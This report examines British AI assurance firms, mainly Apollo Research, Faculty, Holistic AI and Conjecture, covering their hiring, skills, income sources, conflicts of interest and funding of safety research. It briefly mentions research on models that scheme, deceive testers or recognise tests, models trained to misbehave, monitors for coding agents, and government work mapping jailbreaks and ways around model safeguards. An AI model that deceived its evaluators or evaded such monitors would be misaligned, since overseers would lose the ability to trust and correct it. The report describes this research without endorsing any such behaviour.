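Apollo's scheming team has the jobs that are most clearly research. In November 2026, Built In London's *Apollo Research* listed a job studying why models seek reward and how they recognise tests. The work includes making "model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the behaviour. In *Careers at Apollo*, Apollo asks applicants for research roles to have direct experience relevant to scheming, deception or the control of AI systems. Apollo says it cares more about what people have built or written than about their credentials.

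Another of the November adverts was for embedded evaluations, with some recruits working on site at AI companies. They would look for strange behaviour in messy data and write reports that important decisions might depend on. Apollo also wanted them to research scheming and develop new tools, so the job combined research with a service to developers.

Apollo's monitoring team has a research group and a product group. The researchers build and attack monitors for coding agents, and the engineers turn the results into a commercial product, Watcher. Even the research job has commercial constraints. Recruits have to balance accuracy against cost and speed, because a monitor that catches every dangerous action is of little use to a customer if it is too expensive or makes the agent wait.

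Apollo's governance staff study loss of control, AI companies' internal use of their own models, and the automation of AI research. They also brief governments, including members of US congressional committees and the intelligence community, and some of their writing is not public. One of them, Matteo Pistillo, is qualified as a lawyer in New York and the EU, according to Lawfare's *Matteo Pistillo*. He advises AI companies as well as governments, but his published work is on subjects such as loss of control rather than routine compliance.

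In May 2026 Apollo Research had three people in its new San Francisco office and hoped to have at least ten by the end of the year. It also planned to open a Washington office in June to work on national security and on how the US government buys AI. The expansion brings Apollo, a London firm, closer to American developers and officials, and a growing share of its jobs may be outside Britain.

Product hiring does not seem to have overtaken research hiring. In June, Apollo advertised three jobs on its product team, for two engineers and a researcher, and four on its research team, for two researchers and two software engineers. All three November adverts were for research, including the monitoring job.

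But those lists miss some product jobs. Apollo has also advertised for an engineering manager, a full-stack engineer, a security engineer and a "forward deployed engineer" to work on Watcher. A forward deployed engineer usually works directly with customers to make a product fit their systems, so this may be Apollo's closest equivalent to a client-delivery role. The product team recently started from almost nothing, so it has probably grown faster than the research team in percentage terms, even if it is still smaller.

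The job of Apollo Research's chief executive, Hobbhahn, may be a better sign of the company's direction than its number of job adverts. Apollo's team page lists him under "Monitoring & Product", while Alexander Meinke leads research. If the head of a small company spends much of his time on one part of it, that part is likely to get more attention than its headcount suggests.

### How many people at Faculty work on safety

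Faculty had about 400 staff when Accenture agreed to buy it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK's Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). Neither company seems to have published how many of them worked on AI safety.

If safety's share of Faculty's staff matched its share of the firm's job adverts, between 50 and 80 people would work on safety. The number of researchers is probably lower. In its advert for a *Principal Research Scientist* to lead the safety research agenda, Faculty calls the research team "small, high-agency". The wider safety group also includes people who test models for clients or manage the projects.

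Faculty's structure makes the number harder to find. Another of its adverts, *Senior Manager AI Safety*, places the role in a business unit called "National Security and AI Safety". The unit tests models for frontier developers but also does national security and intelligence work, so a headcount for the whole unit would include people who don't work on frontier safety research.

Faculty wants different backgrounds for different safety jobs:

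- **Research scientists** need a record of AI research, usually publications, and experience of studying a model's internal workings. Faculty's *Senior Research Scientist* lists current topics that include interpretability, "goal drift" (an agent gradually losing sight of its original aim) and ways to make a model forget dangerous knowledge.
- **Senior managers** lead the delivery of evaluations and red-teaming for clients.
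- **Machine-learning engineers** build the software for tests, advise clients and, in some posts, work with frontier developers on sandboxes, the closed environments in which a model can act without affecting real systems.

Faculty's research scientist job is the closest to the work of Apollo's scheming team. Faculty wants someone who can take original research from a first question to a published paper, and some of the job's topics, such as goal drift, bear directly on loss of control. A firm that only wanted to sell standard tests wouldn't need those skills.

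After the Accenture deal, Faculty also created a post for someone to lead its technical safety work, advertised as *Technical Director of AI Safety*. The director will design a research programme and build a new team, which the company still has to hire. Candidates need strong publications and expertise in alignment or interpretability, and have to present a research proposal in a 90-minute interview. They also need "strong commercial acumen", because the director will work with commercial teams to match research spending to clients' needs. Faculty clearly intends to do research, but expects it to help the business.

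### Holistic AI's mixture of skills

Holistic AI's staff, like its two founders, come from both technical and non-technical fields. The company's *Help the world trust the AI it runs on* describes one founder, Koshiyama, as coming from machine learning and the other, Kazim, from philosophy and ethics. The company calls its staff "engineers, scientists and policy experts", and says that a regulation expert, a data scientist and an engineer develop each feature together.

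These hires make sense for a company that sells compliance software. Suppose a new law requires employers to test hiring tools for bias. The regulation expert works out which tools and groups of people the law covers, the data scientist chooses a way to measure bias, and the engineer builds the test into the platform. This work takes skill and may involve a hard statistical problem, but it starts from a question set out in the law. A researcher studying scheming has to work out what to ask.

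Holistic AI warns applicants that every team talks to customers, and one of its working principles is "The regulation is the deadline". It also says the job may not suit anyone who thinks AI governance is paperwork.

The commercial staff are harder to count. An old Holistic AI advert for an Inbound Marketing Executive in London offered £30,000 to £45,000 and gave the company's size as 21 to 100 employees. That range is too wide to help much, and the company doesn't seem to publish a full staff list. The CorrSteer paper shows that the company also shares some of its research capacity with University College London.

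### Plans for an assurance profession

Of the three firms, Holistic AI comes closest to the mix of machine learning, law, governance and standards skills that DSIT thought assurance would need. Apollo has some legal and policy expertise, but its technical recruits need knowledge of deception in language models far more than knowledge of ISO standards. An excellent researcher on AI scheming could be useless at preparing a company for certification, and a certification expert is at least as likely to be useless at research on scheming.

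DSIT said in its 2025 roadmap that nobody had settled which skills an assurance professional needs. Some certificates existed, but their quality was hard to judge, and no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, issued one. "There's no university course for this," one speaker says in ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, adding that people have to teach themselves.

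The government considered three ways to raise standards. It could certify or register individual professionals, certify particular processes such as bias audits, or accredit whole firms. It chose to start with individuals because it thought the market was too young for the other two. DSIT worried that certifying a process might imply agreement on best practice where none existed, and make it harder for firms to update their methods. This worry is reasonable for ordinary audits, and even more so for tests of scheming, which go out of date quickly.

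A consortium began the work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads it. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* sets out what it should produce in its first year:

- a framework of skills and competencies;
- a voluntary code of ethics, probably with a professional register;
- a list of the information that assurance providers need from clients;
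- recommendations on data standards and on making British qualifications work abroad;
- recommendations for building the profession over the longer term.

The core members include BSI, UKAS, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, but not Apollo, Faculty, Holistic AI or any other specialist AI testing firm. Companies can contribute through an advisory group led by techUK. techUK expects AI auditing to be the first specialism with its own certification (*DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, 2026). At first, the profession will therefore probably suit people who audit companies' systems better than people who study frontier models.

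By early December 2026, the consortium did not seem to have published a draft of either the code or the skills framework. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* gives it an initial period of one year, so the lack of drafts isn't a sign of failure. In September, BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, was still making the general case that the industry needs to "professionalise" (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*). The planned break-up of DSIT, which convened the consortium, could slow its work.

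A code of ethics might still help frontier testers. BCS wants the code to cover independence and accountability, which matter as much when testing a model for OpenAI as when auditing a bank. But a voluntary code has little force unless clients refuse to hire people who break it.

### Movement between firms, government and developers

Frequent moves by researchers between assurance firms, AISI and frontier developers would suggest that all three need similar skills. Nobody seems to have published a count of these moves, and the best-documented examples are temporary or involve whole organisations. The six Apollo staff working inside OpenAI remain Apollo's employees. Faculty says it helped to set up AISI, which shows that expertise has passed from a firm to the state, but not how many people moved.

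The most prominent recent move is that of Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, who would become Accenture's chief technology officer under the sale agreement. He had been closely involved in Faculty's safety work, and the new technical director is supposed to work with him on international debates about AI safety. The Accenture job covers a far larger business, most of which has little to do with frontier risk.

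Close contact with developers can improve an evaluator's work, because someone who has seen how a company trains its models knows where problems might be hidden. It can also weaken the evaluator's independence, because a tester who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to avoid upsetting it, even if the firm's contract doesn't reward a favourable result.

### Why titles and headcounts mislead

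Job titles are a poor guide to what people do. At Apollo, a "Member of Technical Staff" may study scheming or look after computer infrastructure, and the "Applied Control Researcher" belongs to the product team. Outside job boards also mislabel roles. *Faculty Jobs*, for example, called Faculty's senior manager for AI safety an "AI Research Engineer". Faculty wanted its "Head of AI Assurance" to work with leading AI laboratories, though the title suggests a compliance job.

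A small research team can also have disproportionate influence. Ten frontier safety researchers would make up only 2.5% of Faculty's 400 people, but if they invented a better test for dangerous capabilities, their colleagues could run it for every developer that hired Faculty. If they published the method, AISI and rival firms could use it too. Ten extra consultants, by contrast, could help only as many clients as they had time for.

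Researchers can be drawn into client work when a firm is busy. Faculty expects its principal research scientist to set the research agenda, publish papers, mentor a growing team, and help with evaluations and red-teaming for clients. Client work has deadlines that papers usually lack, so a team of ten researchers may do much less research than its size suggests.

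## Who pays the firms, and for what

A firm's income is good evidence of what kind of business it is, because researchers spend time on the work clients pay for. But of the three main firms, only Faculty has a public turnover figure, and none seems to publish a full breakdown of who pays it.

The firms' income comes from five sources. Companies pay for help in complying with laws, standards and policies. Frontier developers pay for tests of their models. Governments buy research. Philanthropists and industry funds give grants. Some firms also earn money from consulting unrelated to assurance. Faculty, for example, builds software for the National Health Service.

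| Kind of income | Apollo | Faculty | Holistic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise compliance | None known | None known | Main business; amount not public |
| Frontier developers | Yes; amount not public | Yes; amount not public | None known |
| Government research contracts | None confirmed | At least £1.84 million, September 2023 to March 2025 | None known |
| Philanthropic or industry grants | Several, including one of $2.18 million | At least one; amount not public | None known |
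| Unrelated consulting | None known | Main business | None known |

"None known" means only that no such income is public. Sales of Watcher, Apollo's monitoring product, don't fit any of the five kinds, because customers buy it mainly to control their own coding agents.

### Faculty's turnover and its work for AISI

Faculty's turnover was £41.73 million in the year to March 2025, up £9.38 million (29%) on the year before, according to Endole's *Faculty Science Limited*, a summary of the company's filed accounts. Staff numbers rose by 66 to 372. *Accenture swoops for UK start-up Faculty amid AI services pivot* (2026) gives the same turnover and reports a pre-tax loss of £3.8 million.

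*Accenture acquires Faculty to build out its AI offence* (Lunden, 2026) puts revenue at just over £53 million for what seems to be the same year. The filed figure of £41.73 million is more reliable. It was worth about $53 million at that year's average exchange rate, so the higher figure is probably in dollars and mislabelled as pounds.

Faculty builds AI systems for customers and, as Lunden explains, also earns fees by training science graduates and placing them with employers. The public sector is a large customer. Rainbow Radio's *British AI startup with government ties is developing tech for military drones* (2025), a repost of a Guardian article, reports that Faculty had won government contracts worth at least £26.6 million, including work for the NHS and the Department for Education. Those contracts probably ran over several years, so their total value can't be compared directly with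 one year's turnover.

Three of Faculty's known government contracts were for AISI or the taskforce that preceded it. The first was worth £487,325 and ran for two months from September 2023, according to Contracts Finder (2023), the government's website for public contracts. Officials did not invite other bids because they thought only Faculty could supply the service, which Find Tender's *AI Safety Research Services* describes as "a unique capability". The taskforce also gave a contract to Advai, another British firm, according to IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023).

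The second award was the largest, at £1,054,475 for three months from January 2024, again without competition. Contracts Finder (2024) lists four subjects:

- models that handle more than one kind of data, such as text and images;
- a system for "jailbreaking", which means getting a model to ignore its safety restrictions;
- the obscuring of biological data;
- spear-phishing, or fraudulent messages aimed at a particular person.

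The third contract was worth £298,630 and covered November 2024 to March 2025. According to the notice on Contracts Finder (2024), AISI wanted a partner to map how attackers might get around the safeguards of selected closed-source models and to contribute directly to AISI's own models of system security. Faculty may not have kept all the money, since the order form, DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), names two subcontractors.

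The previous year's turnover, £32.35 million, follows from the increase in the filed accounts.

| Year to March | Faculty's turnover | Known AISI and taskforce awards | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | £32.35 million | £1,541,800 | 4.8% |
| 2025 | £41.73 million | £298,630 | 0.7% |

The January 2024 award alone was 3.3% of that year's turnover. The award's last 11 days fell in the next financial year, but counting that part of the money in that year would change the shares by less than half a percentage point.

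These percentages are minimum shares for Faculty's safety work as a whole. They leave out whatever OpenAI and other developers paid, which is not public. Faculty tested OpenAI's o1 before its release but has not said which other companies' models it has tested. AISI may also have paid Faculty indirectly. In October 2024 it gave Smarter Society a £2.3 million contract to run a fund for buying outside evaluations, but the notice on Contracts Finder (2025) does not list the evaluators. The government published that notice almost a year after the award, so other contracts may not be public yet.

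Staff numbers also suggest that the missing income is substantial. Faculty's turnover is about £112,000 per employee. At that rate, £298,630 would cover fewer than three people for a year. If Faculty has 50 or more people working on AI safety, as its job adverts might suggest, developers, other clients or Faculty itself must pay for most of them.

All three contracts probably concerned severe risks from frontier models, and the government classed them as research or research and development. None looks like a compliance service. But AISI could keep the results private, in which case the work would not count as frontier safety research.

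### The dispute over Faculty's defence work

Faculty's largest known line of work outside civilian consulting is defence. Jolly (2025) reported in the Guardian article *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech* that Faculty, which has a long record of safety work for the government, was also developing AI for drones. Its partner Hadean, a British start-up, had announced that the two companies were working together on identifying subjects, tracking moving objects and exploring how drones could operate in autonomous swarms. Jolly wrote that this work was understood not to include weapons targeting. Faculty cited confidentiality when asked whether it worked on drones that could apply lethal force.

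The article's critics made two complaints, one of them about the work itself. Natalie Bennett, a Green party peer, pointed out that the government had not fully committed to keeping a human in control of autonomous weapons. A firm known for AI safety might help to build such weapons, which will seem odd to people who think they are dangerous but not necessarily to those who think Britain needs them.

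The other complaint was about conflicts of interest. Bennett objected that Faculty was winning many government AI contracts while testing models for AISI, and so was "doing both roles at the same time". Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, asked how Faculty kept its advice to AISI unbiased, and how it avoided using what it learned there in its other business.

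Faculty answered the first complaint more fully than the second. A spokesperson told the Guardian that the company had "rigorous ethical policies and internal processes", followed the Ministry of Defence's ethical guidelines on AI, and helped defence clients build safer systems. Two months later, the head of its defence team, Andrew van der Lem, said in an interview (Coulter, 2025, *Faculty AI’s defence chief on the promise and perils of military tech*) that staff could opt out of defence projects, that dozens might do so, that nobody had threatened to leave, and that many people had treated the Guardian story "as an advert". Faculty works only with countries allied to the UK.

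Faculty's defence work extends beyond drones. Van der Lem's team tested six uses of AI for the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre, one of which reduced how often satellites needed to send information back to Earth. The team grew from nothing in 2021 to about 70 people, close to a fifth of Faculty's staff. If each member brought in the company's average turnover per employee, defence would have earned Faculty about £8 million in the year to March 2025, or 26 times the AISI award for that year. Defence staff may bring in more or less than the average, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

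Defence income gives Faculty little reason to misreport how easily someone can jailbreak a chatbot. Its relationship with OpenAI is a more direct conflict of interest. Faculty resells OpenAI's models and builds services on them, and AISI hired it to look for weaknesses in the safeguards of closed-source models. If OpenAI's were among them, Faculty was looking for faults in a product it also sold. The government had earlier said of Faculty that "crucially, they are not conflicted through the development of their own model". That is true, but a company can have a stake in a model it didn't develop. DSIT told the Guardian it would not discuss individual contracts.

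The Guardian also had a small conflict, which it disclosed. Its ultimate owner, the Scott Trust, had money in a venture fund that held a minority stake in Faculty, the company the paper was criticising.

### Holistic AI's customers

Holistic AI's income seems to come almost entirely from enterprise compliance. Its named customers include the food and household goods maker Unilever, the engineering group Siemens, and Starling Bank, none of which is a frontier developer.

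A customer's name is weak evidence of a firm's income, because the customer may have bought a single audit or a licence covering thousands of systems. It is also weak evidence of which product the customer bought. Red-teaming for a bank is closer to safety research than an inventory is, but neither necessarily produces new knowledge about severe risks.

No turnover figure for Holistic AI seems to be public. *Company Overview for HOLISTIC AI LIMITED*, its entry in the official Companies House register, lists filing dates but no sales figures. It gives the incorporation date as 20 October 2020 and the type of business as information technology consultancy and services. British law lets small companies leave the profit and loss account out of their public filings, so the missing figures are not a sign of unusual secrecy. Even full British accounts might miss sales made by the American side of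 the business, now that the company has its headquarters in California.

Because of this, nobody outside Holistic AI can tell how much it earns from each law or standard, or whether CorrSteer and its other papers cost it a large share of its income or almost nothing.

### Apollo's grants and fees

While it was still a project of Rethink Priorities, an American research charity, Apollo Research told prospective donors that it relied "primarily on philanthropic funding". Its largest known grant came from Open Philanthropy, a big American funder, which recommended $2,178,700 for general support after an earlier grant in June 2023. General support is unusually useful to a research group because the group can spend it on whatever project looks most promising, whereas a developer's fee pays for a particular test.

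Until Apollo became a separate company in 2026, the charity Rethink Priorities was its fiscal sponsor, which meant receiving money for Apollo and handling its legal and administrative affairs. Rethink Priorities' *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor’s Report* (2025) records $1,938,314 set aside for Apollo at the end of 2024. This money was unspent, so Apollo's income for the year could have been much higher.

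The same accounts give a rough upper limit on what developers paid Apollo. Rethink Priorities counts a sponsored project's income as its own when it has legal control over the project's money, and it seems to have done so with Apollo. Rethink Priorities' total income from customers in 2024 was $1.91 million, including payments for research it did for its own clients, whom the accounts describe as various non-profits. Unless Apollo billed developers through another body, its evaluation fees for 2024 must have been well under $1.9 million. Donors gave Rethink Priorities and its projects $18 million in the same year, so Apollo's statement that it relied mainly on philanthropy looks accurate for that period.

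Evaluation fees have probably grown since then. Apollo has not published the price of its pilot at OpenAI, but the pilot involves two person-years of work. At the midpoint of Apollo's advertised salary range, and including tax, pensions and desks, the staff alone would cost about £400,000, so a fair fee would have to be higher. The balance between grants and fees may be harder to see in future, because private American companies don't generally have to publish their accounts.

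The British government has helped Apollo in a smaller way. According to *AI Futures Grants Partners*, Apollo received a grant to cover costs such as visas and moving belongings for AI researchers and engineers relocating to the UK. The grant makes it easier to hire researchers but doesn't pay for their work.

### The £5 million contract that may not be Apollo's

In July 2025, AISI agreed a contract for research and tests on models' ability to hack and to act on their own. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) gives an initial value of £2.5 million and a maximum of £5 million. Rethink Priorities UK won the contract against 17 other bidders. Its parent was Apollo's fiscal sponsor, but that alone does not show that the money was for Apollo. If it was, even the initial amount would be more than Apollo's largest known grant.

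The public evidence does not establish this. The notice does not name Apollo. Rethink Priorities had set up the British company in 2023 to employ UK-based staff, whichever project they worked on. At the end of 2024 it held money for eight sponsored projects, including Epoch, which also studies AI. Rethink Priorities' *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (2025) mentions support for nine initiatives on catastrophic risk during 2025, one of which was Apollo.

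Earlier contracts don't settle the matter either. AISI paid Rethink Priorities £232,517.64 to create sets of tasks for evaluating AI systems between January and March 2024, according to Contracts Finder (2024). A later order worth £817,500, set out in another DSIT form titled *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), paid for private "capture the flag" evaluations, in which a model must break into a computer system and find hidden text. The form names Crystal Peak as a subcontractor but not Apollo, and the government removed the names of key staff before publishing it.

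Hacking tests are some way from Apollo's speciality, though autonomy tests are closer. Apollo may hold all, part or none of the 2025 contract, so the contract should not count as Apollo's income without better evidence.

The three awards to Rethink Priorities are worth up to £6.05 million, more than three times Faculty's known total. AISI has therefore awarded more of its publicly known evaluation money to a charity and its sponsored projects than to the best-known commercial firm.

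### Grants that commercial firms can win

Some grant programmes support companies. The clearest case is the AI Safety Fund, which pays for research on frontier models. In 2025 it gave more than $5 million to 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo and Faculty among the recipients. Apollo's project was to build monitors that detect scheming in AI agents without access to the models' internal workings, and Faculty's was to automate red-teaming for biological risks.

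The announcement does not give the size of each grant. An equal split would have been at least $455,000 per project, a useful sum for a small research team but only about 1% of Faculty's turnover. None of the 11 grants went to Holistic AI, Advai or Mindgard.

Both funded projects concern severe risks, and an outside reviewer had to judge them worth funding. This is better evidence that a firm does research than its own description of itself. It also shows that a company can do research without funding it from compliance work or even having a surplus.

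AISI's £27 million Alignment Project is larger, but there is less evidence that British assurance firms benefit from it. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the first 60 awards in detail. One went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the others to academics at American universities. AISI presumably chose these three to show the range of the work, so they are not a representative sample, and a commercial British firm could easily be among the other 57. Competition was severe, with more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The programme also favours subjects such as learning theory and economics, in which university departments have an advantage over testing companies.

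### When the tested company pays

When OpenAI pays Apollo to test a model, the company that could suffer from a bad result also decides whether to hire Apollo again. This can affect the evaluator's work even if it falsifies nothing. The evaluator might accept a tight deadline, leave out a test that the developer considers unfair, or choose a milder word in the summary, and each decision could seem reasonable at the time.

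Apollo Research's rules address part of this problem. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the result, and it does not accept general grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a developer may not take part in evaluating that developer. Apollo also turns down work that would misrepresent its findings.

Apollo Research wants developers to pay, and generally asks for the fair market value of the work. It argues that evaluators deserve fair compensation and that evaluation should grow into a proper industry, modelled on larger and older ones. It accepts that other ways of paying may become better later.

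There is a good case for developers paying evaluators a normal fee for a defined job. If evaluators had to work for free, only groups with generous donors could do it, and there would be too few of them to test every important model. Free work can also make access feel like a favour from the developer. A fee makes the relationship clearer and is easier to defend than a large grant with few conditions, which a developer could use to reward a friendly evaluator.

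Even a firm paid a fair price for one evaluation may hope to be hired for the next. Apollo seems particularly exposed to this, because nine of the 13 entries in its list of system cards are for OpenAI. If its fees followed the same pattern, OpenAI would provide more than two-thirds of its income from such work. A fair market price is also hard to determine when there are only a few buyers and a few qualified sellers.

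The AI Safety Fund is an awkward case under Apollo's rules. Its money came from philanthropists and from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Apollo evaluates models for at least two of those companies. The grant probably doesn't break the rule as Apollo words it, because it came from a shared fund rather than directly from a developer. A shared fund is also safer than a direct grant, since no single company can reward or punish an evaluator by itself. But in 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, which those four companies founded, took over management of the fund from the Meridian Institute, which was closing down, and this leaves less distance between the evaluator and the companies it tests.

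Accountants have the same problem, since the companies they audit pay them, but laws and professional rules limit what else they can sell to those clients. Apollo's rules are voluntary, and Apollo decides for itself whether it has followed them. Holistic AI's clients pay for the audit and also choose which of five risks it covers, so a favourable report may not cover the risk that matters most.

Government money avoids the most obvious conflict, because AISI can pay for a test without needing the developer to like the result. Other conflicts remain, as the dispute over Faculty shows, and the tester may still need the developer's permission to study an unreleased model. A philanthropically funded group that depends on one or two large donors has reason to study whatever worries those donors.

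Firms could make these conflicts easier to judge by publishing the share of their income that comes from each developer they test. They could do this without revealing the price of any one contract. A developer that provides 5% of an evaluator's income has much less influence than one that provides 60%, but outsiders can't currently tell which figure is closer to OpenAI's share of Apollo's or Faculty's income.

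## Whether commercial income has reached research

Even a full list of who pays a firm would not show how the firm spends the money. The fee for a bias audit could fund an experiment on scheming, or it could all go to auditors and salespeople.

Commercial income can reach research in two ways. A customer can buy the research itself, as when a developer pays Apollo to find out whether a new model deceives its testers. This clearly happens, though some of the results stay private. A firm can also cross-subsidise research with income from its other work. The claim that compliance firms support frontier safety research depends on this second route, because few banks or drug companies want to buy a study of scheming.

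### What would prove a cross-subsidy

A convincing case needs evidence of three things:

1. a commercial line that makes a profit;
2. a research line that loses money, even after the firm counts the fees and grants it receives for research;
3. a documented transfer from the commercial line to the research line, such as separate accounts for each or a published policy on how the firm spends its profits.

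Suppose a firm earns £5 million from compliance work and makes a surplus of £600,000 on it. Its research costs £700,000 and brings in £300,000 of grants, leaving a gap of £400,000. If the firm fills that gap from the compliance surplus, its compliance customers are subsidising research. If the compliance work instead loses £600,000, and investors put in £1 million to cover both losses, the investors are paying for the research. Outsiders would struggle to tell these situations apart, because in both the firm sells compliance services and publishes papers.

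Separate accounts can also mislead. Suppose the £700,000 includes £500,000 for managers and offices that both teams use. If the accountants charge all of that to compliance, the compliance surplus falls to £100,000, research shows a surplus of £100,000, and the subsidy disappears from the accounts, although no money has moved.

A statement like AE Studio's, that it funds alignment research from consulting profits, would document a subsidy. None of the British firms seems to have published such a statement, but this is only weak evidence against a subsidy, because private companies rarely explain how they spend the profit from each line of business. A company-wide loss or a donor who already covers the cost of the research is stronger evidence against one.

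In the table, "unknown" means that no public figures settle the matter either way.

| Firm | Does a commercial line make a profit? | Does research lose money? | Is there a documented transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Unlikely so far for Watcher; unknown for evaluations | Unknown, since grants cover part of the cost | None known |
| Faculty | Unknown, but the whole company made a loss | Unknown | None known |
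| Conjecture | No sign of it | Almost certainly did | None known |
| Holistic AI | Unknown | Probably | None known |

### Apollo's research came before its product

Apollo Research left the charity Rethink Priorities in January 2026 to become a public benefit corporation. It said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and that a non-profit would find it hard to meet that demand at scale. It also raised a seed round, a young company's first large investment, to build up a separate product team, which makes Watcher. The venture capital firm 50Y led the round, and investors offered more than Apollo accepted. Apollo did not announce the amount.

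The new company also had to buy the rights to some of Apollo's earlier work, which belonged to the non-profit. A charity that gives such rights away is giving its donors' money to the company's shareholders. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property and paid the non-profit the assessed amount, which is not public. Early research is hard to value because much of its worth depends on products not yet built. Donors had also paid for things that a valuation of intellectual property may miss, such as the staff's experience and Apollo's reputation with developers.

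This purchase is the only known transfer of money from the company to a body that funds safety work. Apollo said the non-profit's remaining money would go towards its original mission, for example by supporting the science of scheming or the growth of the evaluations field, so some of the purchase price may pay for research. But the purchase was a single payment for an asset, and the money probably came from investors, since the company had only just begun to build something to sell.

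Most of the known support has gone from research to the product. Apollo says its product team's job is to turn Apollo's research into products, and donors had paid for most of that research. The AI Safety Fund's grant to Apollo was for scheming monitors, which are closely related to Watcher. Philanthropic and industry grants therefore probably helped develop the product before it had any customers.

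So far, Watcher can contribute mainly information to research. According to Apollo Research, the monitoring team uses feedback from customers' agents to improve its monitors, and intends to publish reports on the risks it finds in large numbers of real deployments. Researchers elsewhere could use those reports even if Watcher never made a profit, but the reports would not fund anyone's salary.

Apollo's accounts are not public, so nobody outside the company can rule out a surplus from Watcher. A surplus is unlikely, though, because the product team is new and Apollo raised money from investors to build it. In January, Apollo also expected philanthropy to keep funding part of its governance work and some of its research.

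Evaluations for developers are a more plausible source of surplus, because Apollo has sold them for longer and asks for a market price. But the sums were small in 2024, the latest year for which there is evidence. If Apollo had earned the upper limit of about $1.9 million from developers and kept a fifth as profit, that $380,000 would have paid for little more than one extra researcher. The fees are probably higher now, and a surplus from testing models could already be supporting Apollo's more basic research.

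If Watcher becomes profitable, Apollo's board will have a lot of influence over where the money goes. Apollo has reserved the third and sixth seats as "mission seats" for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board had three seats in January, and the first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress. A mission director can argue for spending a surplus on research when investors would prefer to hire salespeople. But mission directors hold only a third of the seats, and would still hold a third on a board of six. Apollo did not mention a veto in its announcement, but said it was still working on further safeguards.

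### Faculty before and after the sale

Faculty made a loss in the year to March 2025, so it had no overall profit to spend on research. Its consulting might still have made a profit and helped fund another part of the business that spent more than consulting earned.

The seller, Apax (2026), a private equity firm whose digital fund was a major investor in Faculty, announced that the company's revenue had quadrupled in four years and that it had grown from a services business into one with a software platform at its core. The platform, Frontier, helps organisations simulate and improve their decisions, and has sold particularly well in the life sciences. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with frontier safety research. Apax credits investment in Frontier with opening up new growth, and mentions AI safety only as one of Faculty's services, alongside AI strategy and system development.

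An investor announcing a successful sale will naturally talk about growth, so the lack of any mention of a safety research budget is weak evidence that none exists. Still, a fast-growing company that is losing money and investing in a new software platform is unlikely to provide a large research subsidy.

Some of Faculty's safety research received funding from AISI and the AI Safety Fund. If this funding did not cover the full cost, Faculty must have made up the difference from other income or from its investors, but it has not published the figures.

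Accenture completed its purchase of Faculty in March 2026. The safety team seems to have survived, since Faculty was still advertising safety jobs in October. The planned technical director's duty to match research spending to clients' needs is the best hint that Faculty has its own research budget, but it also suggests that the budget has to be justified commercially. The adverts can't show whether the team has done as much research since the sale as before it.

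Accenture, as Faculty's much larger owner, can more easily afford to subsidise safety research. A loss on ten safety researchers would have mattered to Faculty in 2025 but would be negligible for Accenture. Accenture could also easily cut the subsidy, because the people who decide its budgets may know little about the work. Outsiders will find it harder to tell how much the research is subsidised, since transfers inside a large group can make it look more or less profitable than it is.

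The sale could also pay for research by the slower route that Mawby and Landes suggest, if the shareholders gave some of their proceeds to safety work. An Apax partner called Faculty a "unicorn", meaning a start-up worth at least $1 billion, although the companies did not disclose the terms. One per cent of $1 billion would pay for a five-person research team in London for about six years.

### How Conjecture's research became its product

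Conjecture was the most explicit of these firms in setting out to use a business to expand alignment research. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it in London in March 2022. Leahy and Black had earlier helped start EleutherAI, a group that built open versions of large language models. In April 2022, Conjecture (2022) announced that it could best reach its goals as a for-profit company with products on the market.

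The plan depended on investors at least as much as on customers. Conjecture argued that appealing to more investors would make it easier to choose ones who supported its mission, and would let it more securely employ researchers whose ideas might take years to develop. Its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The founders kept complete control of the company.

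Conjecture began with three lines of research:

- It wanted to study language models as simulators that can play many characters, rather than as agents with goals of their own.
- It hoped to develop interpretability methods that would work on models with many billions of parameters, for instance by finding where a model stores a fact and editing it.
- It planned to compare different approaches to alignment and revive ideas that researchers had dropped too early.

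Conjecture also planned to host independent researchers and train new ones. Its *A retrospective after 8 months of work* lists a starting team of three founders and five employees, who spent the first months on research, recruitment, fundraising and a training programme called Refine. Some of this work could count as frontier safety research, but the company kept its findings private by default in case they helped people build dangerous systems.

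In early 2023 Conjecture released Verbalize, a speech-to-text program. By then perhaps a third of the staff were working on products. Transcription has no obvious connection with alignment, so Verbalize looked like an attempt at pure cross-subsidy, in which a company sells whatever it can and spends the profit on research. There is no sign that it ever made enough money for that.

A year later, the company's research and its product had become the same thing. Leahy (2024), in *Conjecture*, reported that most of what the company had tried had failed, and that after "many months of dead ends" it was now "all in" on an idea called cognitive emulation. Such a system breaks a task into small steps like those a person would take, carries out each step with a mixture of language models and ordinary software, and combines the results. Leahy accepted that it might write worse poetry than GPT-4, but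 expected it to do ten simple tasks in order, every time, without getting distracted. He called it the AI that businesses "actually want to buy". The company had 20 people by then and already had its first large customers.

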